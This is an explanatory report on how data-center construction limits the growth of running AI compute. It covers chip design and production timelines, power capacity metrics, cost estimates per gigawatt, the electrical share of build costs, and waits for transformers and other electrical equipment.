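# Data-center construction as a limit on AI compute: electrical work, build costs and build times

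## From a chip design to running AI compute

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computers and supplies them with electricity and cooling. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) fill their largest data centers with AI chips, processors such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) that carry out the arithmetic AI models need. A new AI chip adds to the world's computing power only when it is installed in a data center and has power, cooling and a workload to run. Chips in that state make up *running compute*, as opposed to chips that have only been designed, made or ordered.

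Turning a chip design into running AI compute takes chip designers, semiconductor factories, server makers, electric utilities and construction firms, and each works at its own pace. AI systems have begun to speed up chip design. Some accounts of very fast AI progress rely on that speed-up, so it matters how long the remaining steps take. Much of the public evidence on construction is American. The research institute Epoch AI compiles a database of large AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, and most of the sites in it are in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

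### The steps and how long they take

Chip design begins with an architecture, which sets out the computing units the chip will have and how data will move between them and the memory. Engineers then describe the circuits in code at the register-transfer level (RTL), check that the code behaves as intended, and convert it into a physical layout. Releasing the finished design to the factory is called *tape-out*. Richard Ho, head of hardware at OpenAI, said this work used to take roughly 18 months to two years, in an interview for Tom's Hardware's *'This is how AI should be used'*.

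OpenAI's own first chip, Jalapeño, moved faster, and its history covers most of the chain. It is an inference chip, which runs finished AI models and does not train new ones. OpenAI (2026) announced that it and its partner Broadcom had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with OpenAI's own models speeding up parts of the work. That count leaves out the early stages, because it starts from the first RTL code, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026). In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hires in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. Their figure is the better guide for a company starting from nothing.

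The factory then prints the circuits onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into dies. Packaging joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that in regular production, the factory makes the dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships. Packaging happens about 8 weeks before shipping, and the memory has to be available by then.

A new design takes longer, because engineers have to test the first chips before they order thousands more. Jalapeño's first units came back from the factory in May 2026, six months after tape-out, and three months of testing and software work produced good benchmark results by late August. The first version of a chip rarely goes into production, according to a SemiAnalysis primer on chip design tools. A corrected version needs a new set of masks (the stencils for printing the circuits), which costs tens of millions of dollars and adds months.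 A second version of Jalapeño, with about 25 percent more performance per watt, is already in the factory.

OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production in August and planned to begin deploying it by the end of the year, according to *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026). Shan and colleagues don't expect most of the scheduled output until late 2027, two years after tape-out.

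Established product lines get through this stage sooner. The head of advanced packaging at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said the time from final design to mass production and packaging had fallen from seven quarters to three, according to Taiwanese press reports cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Speeds Advanced Packaging Ramp to Three Quarters, Stresses Local Equipment* (2025). NVIDIA's latest generation, Rubin, roughly fits the three-quarter figure. Shan and colleagues say it taped out in October 2025, and the first systems were starting to ship to customers in late August 2026.

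Server makers mount the packaged chips on boards and the boards in racks, which are metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. One NVIDIA rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a non-AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. That much heat in one rack requires liquid cooling, so not every building with spare floor space can house one.

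Gigawatt-scale data centers take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to their first gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The range is based partly on projected dates.

In the last stage, workers install the racks and connect them to power, coolant and the network, and engineers run trial loads before the chips take on real work. Measured durations for this stage are hard to find. When Epoch AI infers which chips a site contains, it assumes one quarter between a chip's sale and its deployment. This is a modelling convention, but three months is a workable round number.

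### Which steps can overlap

These durations do not simply add up, because much of the work can go on in parallel.

| Step | Rough duration | What can go on at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design, up to tape-out | 16 months for Jalapeño; 18 months to two years by the older norm | Construction of the building; expansion of packaging capacity |
| Tape-out to volume production | Three quarters at best; about two years for most of Jalapeño's output | Construction; work on the chip's software |
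| Manufacture and packaging of one batch | About four months | Production of other batches; construction |
| Building with power and cooling | One to 3.6 years for the first gigawatt | All of the steps above |
| Rack installation, testing, first use | About three months (an assumption) | Construction of later phases on the same site |

TSMC now starts building packaging capacity and ordering equipment while a product is still in development, and adjusts the tools afterward. Data-center construction can overlap even more with chip development. A builder needs to know how much power and cooling the racks will require, and can start long before the chip exists. Large sites also open in stages. In 2025 Epoch AI forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would open its first phase in March 2026 and its last in September 2027. On that schedule, chips could run in one part of the site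 for a year and a half while crews build another.

Some of the order is fixed. No chip ships without its memory, and no rack runs without power. The chips and the building can advance side by side, but both have to be ready before installation can finish:

*start of running compute = the later of (chips ready, building ready) + installation and testing*

Time saved on whichever of the two would have been ready first brings no compute forward. It only lengthens a wait.

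### Power as the measure of capacity

The industry measures data centers by power capacity, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). A 1 GW site draws about as much electricity as a million American homes. Power capacity determines the size of the substation, backup generators and cooling plant, and it stays roughly the same when an operator replaces the chips. A chip count would go out of date with each generation, and floor area would be a poor measure because one rack can draw ten times as much power as another. Power capacity is also hard to increase. Shan and colleagues point out that adding chips and adding grid capacity happen on very different timescales, and they describe OpenAI as short of data-center power and less constrained by money and floor space.

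A figure in gigawatts can mean either of two things. *IT power* is what the servers and network equipment can draw. *Facility power* also includes what cooling, lighting and electrical losses take. The ratio between them at full load is the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE:

*facility power = IT power × peak PUE*

Epoch AI uses a default ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. The price per gigawatt of IT power is therefore higher than the price per gigawatt of facility power for the same building, and comparisons that mix the two are off by 20 to 40 percent.

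Only part of the IT power reaches the AI chips. In a breakdown based mainly on NVIDIA's GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies three overheads to get a total of 2.44: 1.53 for the other components inside the servers, 1.14 for network switches and other equipment outside them, and 1.4 for the facility. A site with 1,000 MW of facility power thus has about 714 MW of IT power. About 627 MW of that goes to the AI servers, including about 410 MW for the GPUs. At the GB200's rating of 1,200 watts per GPU, that is enough for roughly 340,000 GPUs in about 4,700 racks.

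Gigawatts measure the power a site can support, and H100-equivalents measure the computing capacity of its chips. One *H100-equivalent* is the peak performance of a single NVIDIA H100, an earlier-generation GPU. The record IT power of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record computing capacity has doubled every seven, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. These rates imply that the record sites gain roughly 40 percent a year in computing capacity per watt. Better chips account for that gain, and the rest of the growth in computing capacity has to come from more power.

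### Lead time and build rate

The time that one site takes and the amount that an industry can finish in a year are separate quantities. Suppose ten sites are under construction at any moment, each takes two years, and their start dates fall evenly across the calendar. Five sites then open every year. If each has a capacity of 1 GW, the industry adds 5 GW a year, although no customer can have a site sooner than two years after deciding to build it. The two years are the *lead time* and the 5 GW a year is the *build rate*. With steady starts,

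*build rate = capacity under construction ÷ lead time*

A long lead time delays the response to unexpected demand but does not prevent fast growth. If a much better chip appeared tomorrow and operators wanted twice as many sites for it, the first additional site would open in two years, unless someone had already started it based on a forecast. If the industry doubles the number of sites it starts every year, the number it completes also doubles every year. Completions run two years behind, so in any given year the industry finishes a quarter as many sites as it starts.

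A low build rate is a different problem, and faster projects may not fix it. Suppose there are only enough electricians and transformers to complete five sites a year, and each site takes two years, so ten are under way at a time. If builders cut the time per site to one year, they would still complete five a year, with only five under way at a time. Customers would wait less, but total capacity would grow no faster. Raising the build rate would take more electricians and transformers, or designs that need fewer of them.

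### Recursive self-improvement and its three loops

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could also design better machines, which could design better ones in turn. In AI, this process is called *recursive self-improvement* (RSI). AI systems do work that improves the next AI systems, which then do that work better. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, divides the process into three feedback loops in its essay *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Data centers play a different role in each loop.

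In the *software loop*, AI improves algorithms, training data and training methods. These improvements work on chips that are already running, so no round of the loop has to wait for a new data center. Existing data centers still limit how many experiments and copies of an AI system can run at once.

In the *chip-design loop* (Forethought's "chip technology loop"), AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML (which makes the machines that print circuits onto wafers). The same number of factories then produces better chips. An operator can replace old chips with the new ones, so each turn of the loop includes time for manufacture and installation but not for construction. If the operator also keeps the old chips running, the new ones need more power and usually another building.

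The *chip-production loop* increases the number of chips. AI and robots build and run more chip factories, whose chips train and run more AI. Unless new chips draw much less power than older ones, the loop needs more gigawatts of power and new data centers alongside the new factories.

The length of the chain matters most for the chip-design loop. In round numbers from the steps above, design takes 16 months, tape-out to volume production takes 9, a building takes 24, and installation takes 3. If construction begins on the same day as design, the chips are ready in month 25 and the building in month 24, so the compute starts running in month 28. If AI did the design in two weeks, the chips would be ready before month 10, but the building would still take until month 24 and the compute would start running in month 27. Saving 15.5 months on design would therefore bring the compute forward by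 only one month. It would bring the compute forward by the full 15.5 months if a powered building were already standing empty, or full of old chips that the operator was willing to remove.

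## What a gigawatt data center costs and how much of it is electrical work

A one-gigawatt AI data center, with its first set of chips installed, costs roughly $35 billion to $50 billion. Servers and network equipment account for more than half of that. The remaining $13 billion to $15 billion is the *construction cost*, which covers the building, its power supply and cooling, and in some estimates the land.

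Electrical work makes up about half of the construction cost. It includes supplying, installing and testing everything that carries power from the grid or a generator to the server racks, so the figure covers transformers and cables as well as electricians' wages. Press reports often give a range of 45 to 70 percent, which comes from an electricians' union.

### Estimates of the cost per gigawatt

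In November 2025, Epoch AI first estimated the cost of a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. IT hardware accounts for $30 billion, and the other $14 billion covers mechanical and electrical equipment, the building, construction labor and land. In May 2026, Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI gave a lower estimate of $38 billion up front, plus $0.9 billion a year in operating costs.

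Most of the $6 billion gap seems to come from measuring power differently. The May figure is per gigawatt of IT power, which includes the network equipment, while "server power" appears to mean the servers alone. Dividing $44 billion by 1.14, Epoch AI's overhead for equipment outside the servers, gives $38.6 billion. Per gigawatt of facility power, Epoch AI gives a lower figure of about $30 billion, which is roughly $38.6 billion divided by 1.3, its typical ratio of facility power to IT power. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene campus in Texas fits the $30 billion rate. Epoch AI puts its cost at $32 billion and expected it to pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026.

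The two estimates match closely partly by luck, because their inputs differ. The first is a typical value for large sites that Epoch AI tracks. For the second, Epoch AI modelled a hypothetical site owned by a large US cloud company, with only NVIDIA GB200 systems and all its power from the grid. A company that built its own gas plant would pay more up front.

The brokerage Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $35 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). That is $5.9 million per GB200 rack, of which $3.4 million is for computing hardware and $2.5 million is for physical infrastructure. GPUs make up 39 percent of the total, networking about 13 percent, and mechanical and electrical systems close to a third.

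NVIDIA itself estimated $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt at the time. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon thought the company was looking ahead to later chips that would cost more per rack, and a more recent estimate from Foxconn, a Taiwanese server manufacturer, is consistent with that. Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, put the cost of a gigawatt of NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin systems at up to $47 billion. Liu counted 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, or $32.4 billion in total, which leaves $14.6 billion for everything else.

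| Estimate | Servers | Total per GW | IT hardware | Everything else | Meaning of "gigawatt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | Typical of tracked sites | $44B | $30B | $14B | Server power |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | GB200 | $38B | about $25B* | about $13B* | IT power |
| Bernstein, November 2025 | GB200 | $35B | about $20B* | about $15B* | Not stated |
| Foxconn, for Vera Rubin | Vera Rubin | up to $47B | about $32B* | about $15B* | Not stated |

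*Calculated from the published figures.*

Estimates for hardware range from $20 billion to $32 billion, while those for everything else range from $13 billion to $15 billion. The costs in the second column are less uniform than they look, because the estimates don't all define a gigawatt the same way. Bernstein's numbers imply about 5,900 racks per gigawatt, or 170 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's power breakdown implies about 150 kilowatts of IT power for the same rack, so Bernstein's gigawatt probably includes some of the cooling. Still, nothing in these estimates suggests that the move to Vera Rubin has made the building much more expensive per gigawatt, since the extra money goes into the racks.

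### From up-front cost to yearly cost

Servers wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and a building lasts much longer. Adding their prices together hides that difference. To compare them, Epoch AI turns each up-front cost into a yearly one with a *capital recovery factor* (CRF):

*yearly cost = up-front cost × CRF*

*CRF = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)*

Here *n* is the equipment's lifetime in years and *r* is the discount rate, the yearly return that the project's lenders and shareholders require. The calculation is the same as for a mortgage with equal annual payments. Each payment covers interest and repays some of the loan, and the last one clears the debt at the end of the equipment's life. A shorter life means fewer payments, so each has to be larger.

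Epoch AI's factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the facility. A billion dollars of servers therefore costs $240 million a year, and a billion dollars of building costs $130 million. Epoch AI's total of $8.5 billion a year, combined with these factors, implies that the $38 billion consists of about $25 billion of IT hardware and $13 billion of everything else. (The published numbers are round, so either part could be off by a billion or so.) The yearly bill is then:

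- IT hardware: $25 billion × 0.24 = $6.0 billion
- Everything else: $13 billion × 0.13 = $1.7 billion
- Operating costs: $0.9 billion

The sum is $8.6 billion, which matches the published total apart from rounding. Servers, excluding network equipment, make up 60 percent of it. Electricity costs about $0.6 billion, at Epoch AI's assumed price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and an average load of 71 percent. Bernstein and Foxconn both put the electricity bill at $1.3 billion a year. Bernstein's figure assumes a full gigawatt running continuously at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, so it is closer to an upper limit. Even at that price, power costs much less than the hardware. Liu put the hardware's yearly depreciation at six times the power bill.

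Server lifetime affects the annual cost more than any of these operating costs. According to Epoch AI, the site would cost about $13 billion a year if the IT equipment lasted three years and about $7 billion if it lasted seven. At a discount rate of 9 percent, chosen here for illustration, the factor in the formula is 0.40 for three years and 0.20 for seven. The shorter lifetime therefore adds $5 billion a year on $25 billion of hardware, while the building and operating costs stay at $2.6 billion.

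Nobody knows yet how long the current generation of AI servers will stay worth running, which depends partly on how quickly better chips arrive. If automated chip design leads operators to replace their servers after three years instead of five or six, the yearly cost of each site rises toward the higher figure, even though the building and its electrical system remain in use.

### The claim that electrical work is 45 to 70 percent of construction cost

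Electrical work accounts for 45 to 70 percent of total data center construction costs, according to the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), a union that represents electricians in the United States and Canada (cited in Fore, 2026, *A dire electrician shortage is a 'life or death' threat*, Fortune).

The union's own wording is narrower. IBEW's *The DATA CENTER Surge* (about 2025) gives the range as the share of the construction budget that goes to the electrical subcontractor, the firm hired to do the electrical work. An older IBEW article, *A 21st Century Goldrush Inside the Race to Store the World’s Data*, written when the pandemic had pushed up demand for online services, gives the same range as an estimate by Paul Mella, then chief executive of the electrical contractor Dynalectric D.C., and Ron Rockwood, president of the developer Sabey Data Centers. The article adds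 that the share varies with the building's design.

The claim rests on the judgment of two people, made before the current wave of AI data centers and without published budgets to support it. Both were well placed to judge, since Mella's firm had built nearly 1,700 MW of data centers and Rockwood's company, Sabey, pays for them. Both also had ties to the union, as Mella was a longtime member and one of the union's pension plans owned part of Sabey.

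Neither article lists what the subcontractor's payment covers. Besides wages, it would normally include materials, overhead, profit and any equipment the subcontractor supplies. Some owners buy generators and switchgear (the cabinets of switches and circuit breakers that control and protect the power supply) directly from manufacturers, which reduces the subcontractor's share but not the cost of the electrical system. That may be one reason the range is so wide.

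A better-defined figure comes from the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend, which collects cost data from actual projects. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* (2025) has an average breakdown for US data centers, with equipment included:

| Part of construction cost | Air-cooled | Liquid-cooled |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical, with equipment | 54% | 48% |
| Mechanical (mainly cooling), with equipment | 22% | 33% |
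| Building shell and architectural work | 14% | 9% |
| Main contractor's site costs and fees | 10% | 10% |

Both electrical shares fall in the lower half of the union's range. They also strongly suggest that the range includes equipment, because labor alone could hardly reach 45 percent of the construction cost, let alone 70, if the electrical system with its equipment averages about half. A 70 percent share is possible for an unusual design, but the cooling, the building and the main contractor, which take 46 to 52 percent in Turner & Townsend's averages, would have to fit into the other 30 percent.

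The liquid-cooled column is the relevant one for AI data centers. Its electrical share is lower mainly because cooling costs more. Turner & Townsend finds that liquid-cooled data centers in the US cost 7 to 10 percent more to build than air-cooled ones of similar IT capacity. If an air-cooled building costs $100, about $54 is electrical and $22 mechanical. The liquid-cooled equivalent costs about $108, with $52 electrical and $36 mechanical. Electrical spending hardly changes, while spending on cooling rises by more than 60 percent. Some AI data centers can also manage with less backup power than cloud data centers, because interrupting a training run does less harm than interrupting a bank's website. Less backup power would lower the electrical share further, though generating power on site would raise it.

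A rough check against Bernstein's breakdown suggests that electrical work could plausibly make up around half of the cost without IT hardware. Generators and turbines make up about 6 percent of total spending, transformers 5 percent, and uninterruptible power supplies (batteries and electronics that bridge the seconds before a generator starts) 4 percent. Together these are 15 percent of the total, or about 35 percent of the cost without IT hardware. Switchgear, cables and installation add to this share.

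**The electrical share covers equipment as well as labor.** If Bernstein's proportions hold for the projects in Turner & Townsend's sample, those three kinds of equipment take up about two-thirds or more of the electrical budget. The rest has to cover electricians' wages, switchgear, cable and the contractor's profit. The comparison is loose, since Bernstein's figure includes turbines for on-site power that Turner & Townsend may leave out. Even so, electricians' share of construction spending is far below the 45 to 70 percent that goes to electrical work.

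The percentage also applies only to construction cost. On Epoch AI's first estimate, 45 to 70 percent of the $14 billion construction cost is $6.3 billion to $9.8 billion, or 14 to 22 percent of the $44 billion total. Turner & Townsend's 48 percent gives $6.7 billion, or 15 percent of the total. The share is smaller in yearly terms because electrical systems outlast servers. With Epoch AI's second estimate and its factor of 0.13 for the facility, electrical work comes to about $0.8 billion a year, just under a tenth of the cost of owning and running the site.

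### Why a small share of the cost can hold up a whole site

An input's share of the cost doesn't measure how hard it is to replace. Transformers are about 5 percent of Bernstein's total, yet $20 billion of computing hardware cannot run without them. Tolomia (2026), in *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag*, cites a Wood Mackenzie survey that found large transformers take more than two years to arrive on average. Electricians are also hard to replace. Fore reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has called the shortage of electrical workers the main problem slowing the company's data center expansion in the US.

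Delay is expensive because the servers cost so much. At Epoch AI's annual cost factor of 0.24, $25 billion of IT hardware costs $500 million a month whether or not it is running. Electrical work on the same site costs about $6.2 billion. If the servers have already arrived, paying the electrical contractor 20 percent more to finish three months sooner would add $1.2 billion but avoid $1.5 billion in idle hardware costs, before counting any revenue from customers. An operator that timed its chip orders to match the building would avoid some of the idle cost of a delay but would still lose the revenue.

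Brian Brobst, a vice president at the electrical contractor Rosendin, told the IBEW that speed matters more than holding down costs, because a data center starts earning money as soon as it is finished.

This willingness to pay can shorten one site's lead time well before it raises the industry's build rate. A company that offers more overtime, or outbids a rival for a place in a factory's order book, can open its own site sooner. The rival then waits longer, unless the higher price also attracts new workers or leads manufacturers to expand. Overtime adds some hours immediately, but only up to a limit. Jacobs's *Data centers are now the fastest-growing part of US construction* quotes Michael Guckes, chief economist at the data firm ConstructConnect, as saying that once a project has hired every contractor in its own state and the surrounding ones, it "just can't move physically any faster."

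### Construction costs in 2025 and 2026

Turner & Townsend's index is the most useful public measure of construction costs because it tracks the cost per watt of the same kind of building each year. That building is an air-cooled data center with 60 MW of IT power, and the cost excludes land, utility connections and IT equipment, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات بين الأسواق الخمسة الأقل تكلفة لبناء مراكز البيانات*, an Arabic newspaper report on the latest edition. One dollar per watt equals $1 million per megawatt, or $1 billion per gigawatt.

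The index rose 9.0 percent in 2024 and 5.5 percent in 2025. US costs then rose 13 percent in 2026, about three times the average yearly rate of the past decade, according to International Business Times' *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%* (2026). Costs also rose 13 percent in Europe and 6 percent globally, Al Bayan reports. The price in Silicon Valley rose from $13.30 per watt in the 2025 index to $15.01 in the 2026 index, while the price in Dallas is $10.51, according to UA.News' *US data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026*.

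Data centers in North America now cost an average of $12.06 per watt to build, and those designed for AI cost about 10 percent more in the US, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf leads the world on data center construction costs* (2026). At those rates, an AI data center costs $13.3 billion per gigawatt of IT power. This agrees with the table of estimates above, but it doesn't independently confirm Epoch AI's second figure, which uses an earlier Turner & Townsend index for the cost of the facility.

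An average premium of 7 to 10 percent for AI data centers, based on projects of similar size, is better evidence for the typical site than other, higher estimates, some of which mislead. Tolomia, for example, reports that AI facilities can cost $20 million per megawatt or more, compared with $10 million to $12 million for standard ones. Some designs may well cost that much. Turner & Townsend itself cautions that costs for AI data centers vary widely and that it does not yet have extensive global data on them.

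Tolomia also cites an 80 percent rise in cost per square foot, from $534 to $960, in the year to November 2025. Much of the increase could come from fitting more power into each square foot, which makes floor space more expensive even if the price per megawatt stays the same. Inflation also cannot explain why the cost of an Oracle campus in Michigan went from an estimated $7 billion to $16 billion in about a year. The developer did not answer questions about the difference, so the two figures may cover different things.

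Construction costs in general also rose, but much more slowly. The Beck Group, a Dallas builder, expects US construction costs to rise 4.1 to 4.6 percent in 2026, according to Contractor's *Beck Raises 2026 Construction Cost Escalation Outlook to 4.1%-4.6%*. The rest of the increase in data center costs comes from something specific to data centers or to the places where companies build them. Iacobacci (2026), in *US Data Centre Boom Raises Costs Across Construction Markets*, an analysis for the consultancy Oxford Economics, finds that costs in the main data center markets are rising at about twice the national rate, as developers compete for skilled workers and key materials.

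Turner & Townsend attributes these costs mainly to speed. Demand for sites has outgrown the supply of land with power and workers to build on it, and owners want the work done quickly. Contractors charge for overtime and extra staff and add a margin in case they miss the deadline. UA.News reports that only slightly more than a quarter of the people in the firm's survey thought their contractors had enough capacity for the backlog. Larger projects do not necessarily cost less per watt, because they face the same shortages of labor and equipment.

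The property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield puts more weight on materials. *Construction Commodity Prices Jump 13.3% as Materials Take Over Cost Pressure*, Contractor's summary of its findings from September 2026, reports that prices rose over the year by 13.0 percent for electrical machinery and equipment, 9.0 percent for switchgear and 39.3 percent for copper scrap. Tariffs, limited metal supplies and demand from data centers all contributed. The skilled-labor part of a widely used building cost index rose only 1.5 percent over the same period.

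These accounts may be compatible. An index of ordinary wage rates for all construction would leave out much of what a rushed data center project pays for labor, such as overtime, a second shift or a contractor's charge for risk. Electricians' standard wages could therefore rise slowly while the labor cost of a rushed project rises fast. The available figures do not break down the 13 percent by cause.

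Paul Barry, who leads Turner & Townsend's data center work in North America, expects US cost growth to slow to between 6 and 10 percent over the next year, partly because many large contracts already include the risk of further increases. If costs instead rose another 13 percent from $12.06 per watt, repeating the 2026 increase, that would add only about $1.6 billion per gigawatt, or roughly 4 percent of the up-front cost of a complete site in Epoch AI's second estimate. By comparison, Foxconn's figure for Vera Rubin hardware is about $12 billion per gigawatt higher than Bernstein's figure for GB200 hardware.

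## The electrical system, its equipment and the grid connection

The electrical system of a large AI data center takes power from a transmission line at hundreds of thousands of volts and delivers it to chips that run at about one volt. It also has to keep the servers running when the grid fails. Some equipment takes two years or more to arrive, and getting a grid connection often takes longer than constructing the building. Some developers now generate power on site to avoid waiting for a connection, usually at a higher price per kilowatt-hour.

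### From the high-voltage line to the chip

Utilities send power over long distances at high voltage because that takes less current, and less current means less heat lost in the wires. For the three-phase alternating current (AC) that grids carry, the approximate relation is:

*current = power ÷ (√3 × voltage)*

Delivering a gigawatt takes about 1,700 amperes at 345,000 volts, a common transmission voltage in the United States, and 1.2 million amperes at 480 volts, which is typical inside American data halls. The heat lost in a given wire rises with the square of the current, so designers keep the voltage high until the power is close to the racks.

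Large power transformers at the site's substation make the first big reduction in voltage, bringing it down to a medium level. The models in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) use 34,500 volts for this level. Cables carry the power across the campus to smaller transformers near the data halls, which lower the voltage to 480 volts. Power supplies in the racks then convert the power to the direct current (DC) that chips need.

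Switchgear sits between these stages. Its breakers cut the current within a fraction of a second of a short circuit, and its switches let crews isolate one part of the system while the rest stays on. If the grid fails, batteries in the uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) keep the servers running until the backup generators start.

Many large data centers duplicate parts of this chain. In the most cautious design, every component from the utility feed to the UPS has a full backup, according to the Institute for Progress' *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024). This design requires about twice as much of most equipment.

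The usual division of work looks like this, although it varies between projects:

| Part | What it does | Who usually installs it | What has to be ready first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission line | Connects the site to the grid | The utility or its contractors | Grid studies, connection agreement, permits |
| Substation | Steps power down to medium voltage | The utility, or a high-voltage contractor working for the owner | Foundations, delivery of the large transformers |
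| Medium-voltage cables and switchgear | Route power across the campus | Electrical contractor | Trenches, cable ducts, equipment pads |
| Hall transformers and low-voltage switchgear | Supply each hall at 480 volts | Electrical contractor | Pads, weatherproof electrical rooms |
| Backup generators | Supply power in a long outage | Electrical contractor, with the manufacturer's technicians | Pads, fuel tanks, controls |
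| UPS | Bridges the gap before the generators start | Electrical contractor, with the manufacturer's technicians | Clean, cooled rooms |
| Distribution units and overhead power rails | Carry power to the racks | Electrical contractor | An enclosed hall |
| Server racks | Convert power to DC and use it | The server maker's or operator's crew | Tested power and cooling |

Crews can do much of this work at the same time. For example, electricians can wire a hall while the substation is still a concrete pad. But crews have to switch the system on in order, from the source to the racks, and test each part before it receives power, so one missing item can delay everything after it.

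### Commissioning

Before the servers start running, a commissioning team tests the electrical and cooling systems in stages. Engineers first test the switchgear, generators and UPS units at the factory. After delivery, they check each unit for damage and each connection for faults, then switch the units on one at a time. Next, they test each system with *load banks*, large heaters that draw as much power as the servers will.

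In the last stage, the team runs a whole data hall on load banks and cuts the grid supply. The batteries have to carry the load until the generators start, and the cooling has to recover before the hall overheats. They then repeat the test with individual components switched off, to check that the backups take over.

This test comes late because almost everything else has to be finished first. A hall with working power but half-finished cooling, for example, can't run at full load for long. If a breaker trips when it shouldn't, engineers have to find the cause, fix it and repeat every test the fix affects, and extra people do little to speed that up. Skipping tests isn't worth the risk, because a damaged generator could take two years to replace.

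Problems during commissioning can involve basic design choices. In ENR's *CEO: Power Isn't the Only Electrical Challenge for AI Data Centers*, an industry consultant describes a mechanical engineer who had to stand in for an electrical engineer and help change voltages on the spot to get a site through commissioning. The article's author sells electrical design software, so he has an interest in such stories, but this one shows how a shortage of specialists can delay a nearly complete site.

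The grid operator runs its own tests, and unexpected problems in them can delay the opening, according to *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a review by engineers at Aalborg University in Denmark. Some operators require a data center to stay connected through brief voltage dips. Some also limit how fast its demand can change, to 10 MW per minute in the Canadian province of Alberta and 60 MW per minute in Denmark. At Alberta's limit, a 1 GW site would take 100 minutes to go from zero to full load. AI servers can change their power draw within milliseconds, and thousands of them often do so together, so a site may need batteries or control software to smooth the swings.

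Large sites open in stages, so developers can recover some of the lost time by commissioning halls one by one. They can also run many tests on generator power before the grid connection is ready.

### Waiting times for equipment

Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* reports the most widely cited US figures, which come from a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025. *Supply chain*, a market review by the construction consultancy Linesight, has figures for the Americas that run into 2026. *US power companies face long waits for transformers amid data center surge* (Balaraman, 2026) gives a newer figure for transformers.

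| Equipment | Reported wait | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | 128 weeks on average | Second quarter of 2025 | Power Magazine |
| Transformers for utilities | Over 160 weeks | July 2026 | Balaraman |
| Transformers that connect power plants to the grid | 144 weeks on average | Second quarter of 2025 | Power Magazine |
| Large backup generators | 100 to 105 weeks | 2025 into 2026 | Linesight |
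| Switchgear, UPS and distribution units | Mostly 30 to 40 weeks | 2026 | Linesight |
| Cooling equipment | 26 to 40 weeks | First quarter of 2026 | Linesight |
| Gas turbines for power plants | Four to seven years | 2026 | Newkirk and colleagues |

The average wait for a transformer rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Current estimates range from just over one year to five. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts the wait at more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 months for the largest. In S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026), Andreas Schierenbeck, who runs Hitachi Energy, the world's largest transformer maker, says waits are as long as 40 months. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports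 three to five years for the biggest units.

Much of the disagreement about transformer lead times comes from comparing averages with worst cases, and large transformers with small ones. Two to three years is a reasonable planning figure for a large unit from a major manufacturer.

Some buyers may be able to get transformers sooner. Patrick Tarver, a broker, told Power Magazine that there is no shortage and that he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings. He blames long waits on utilities' rules about which suppliers they can use. Tarver earns a margin on every sale, and his figure leaves out the design work before approval. Still, it is close to the low end of Rystad Energy's range, so flexibility about suppliers probably saves time.

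Estimates of switchgear lead times also vary. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* gives up to 80 weeks for medium-voltage units in North America, about twice Linesight's figure. The Next Web reports that some suppliers have committed nearly all their production through 2028. Linesight regards backup generators, which get less attention than transformers, as the item that determines the schedule of many data centers.

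A long wait for equipment delays a site only if the builder orders too late. Balaraman reports that Roseville Electric, a city-owned utility in California, buys equipment five years ahead. A large cloud company can do the same and decide later which site gets each transformer, although smaller companies that order afterward may wait longer.

### Why manufacturers have been slow to add capacity

Demand grew much faster than manufacturers had planned for. US demand for power transformers rose 119 percent between 2019 and 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in Power Magazine. The low-margin, capital-intensive industry had underinvested in American factories for years. RMI's *Solving the Gridlock* adds that executives doubt the current demand will last because earlier booms ended in busts. Their caution is understandable, because a factory takes many years to pay for itself and AI companies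 could cut their orders much sooner.

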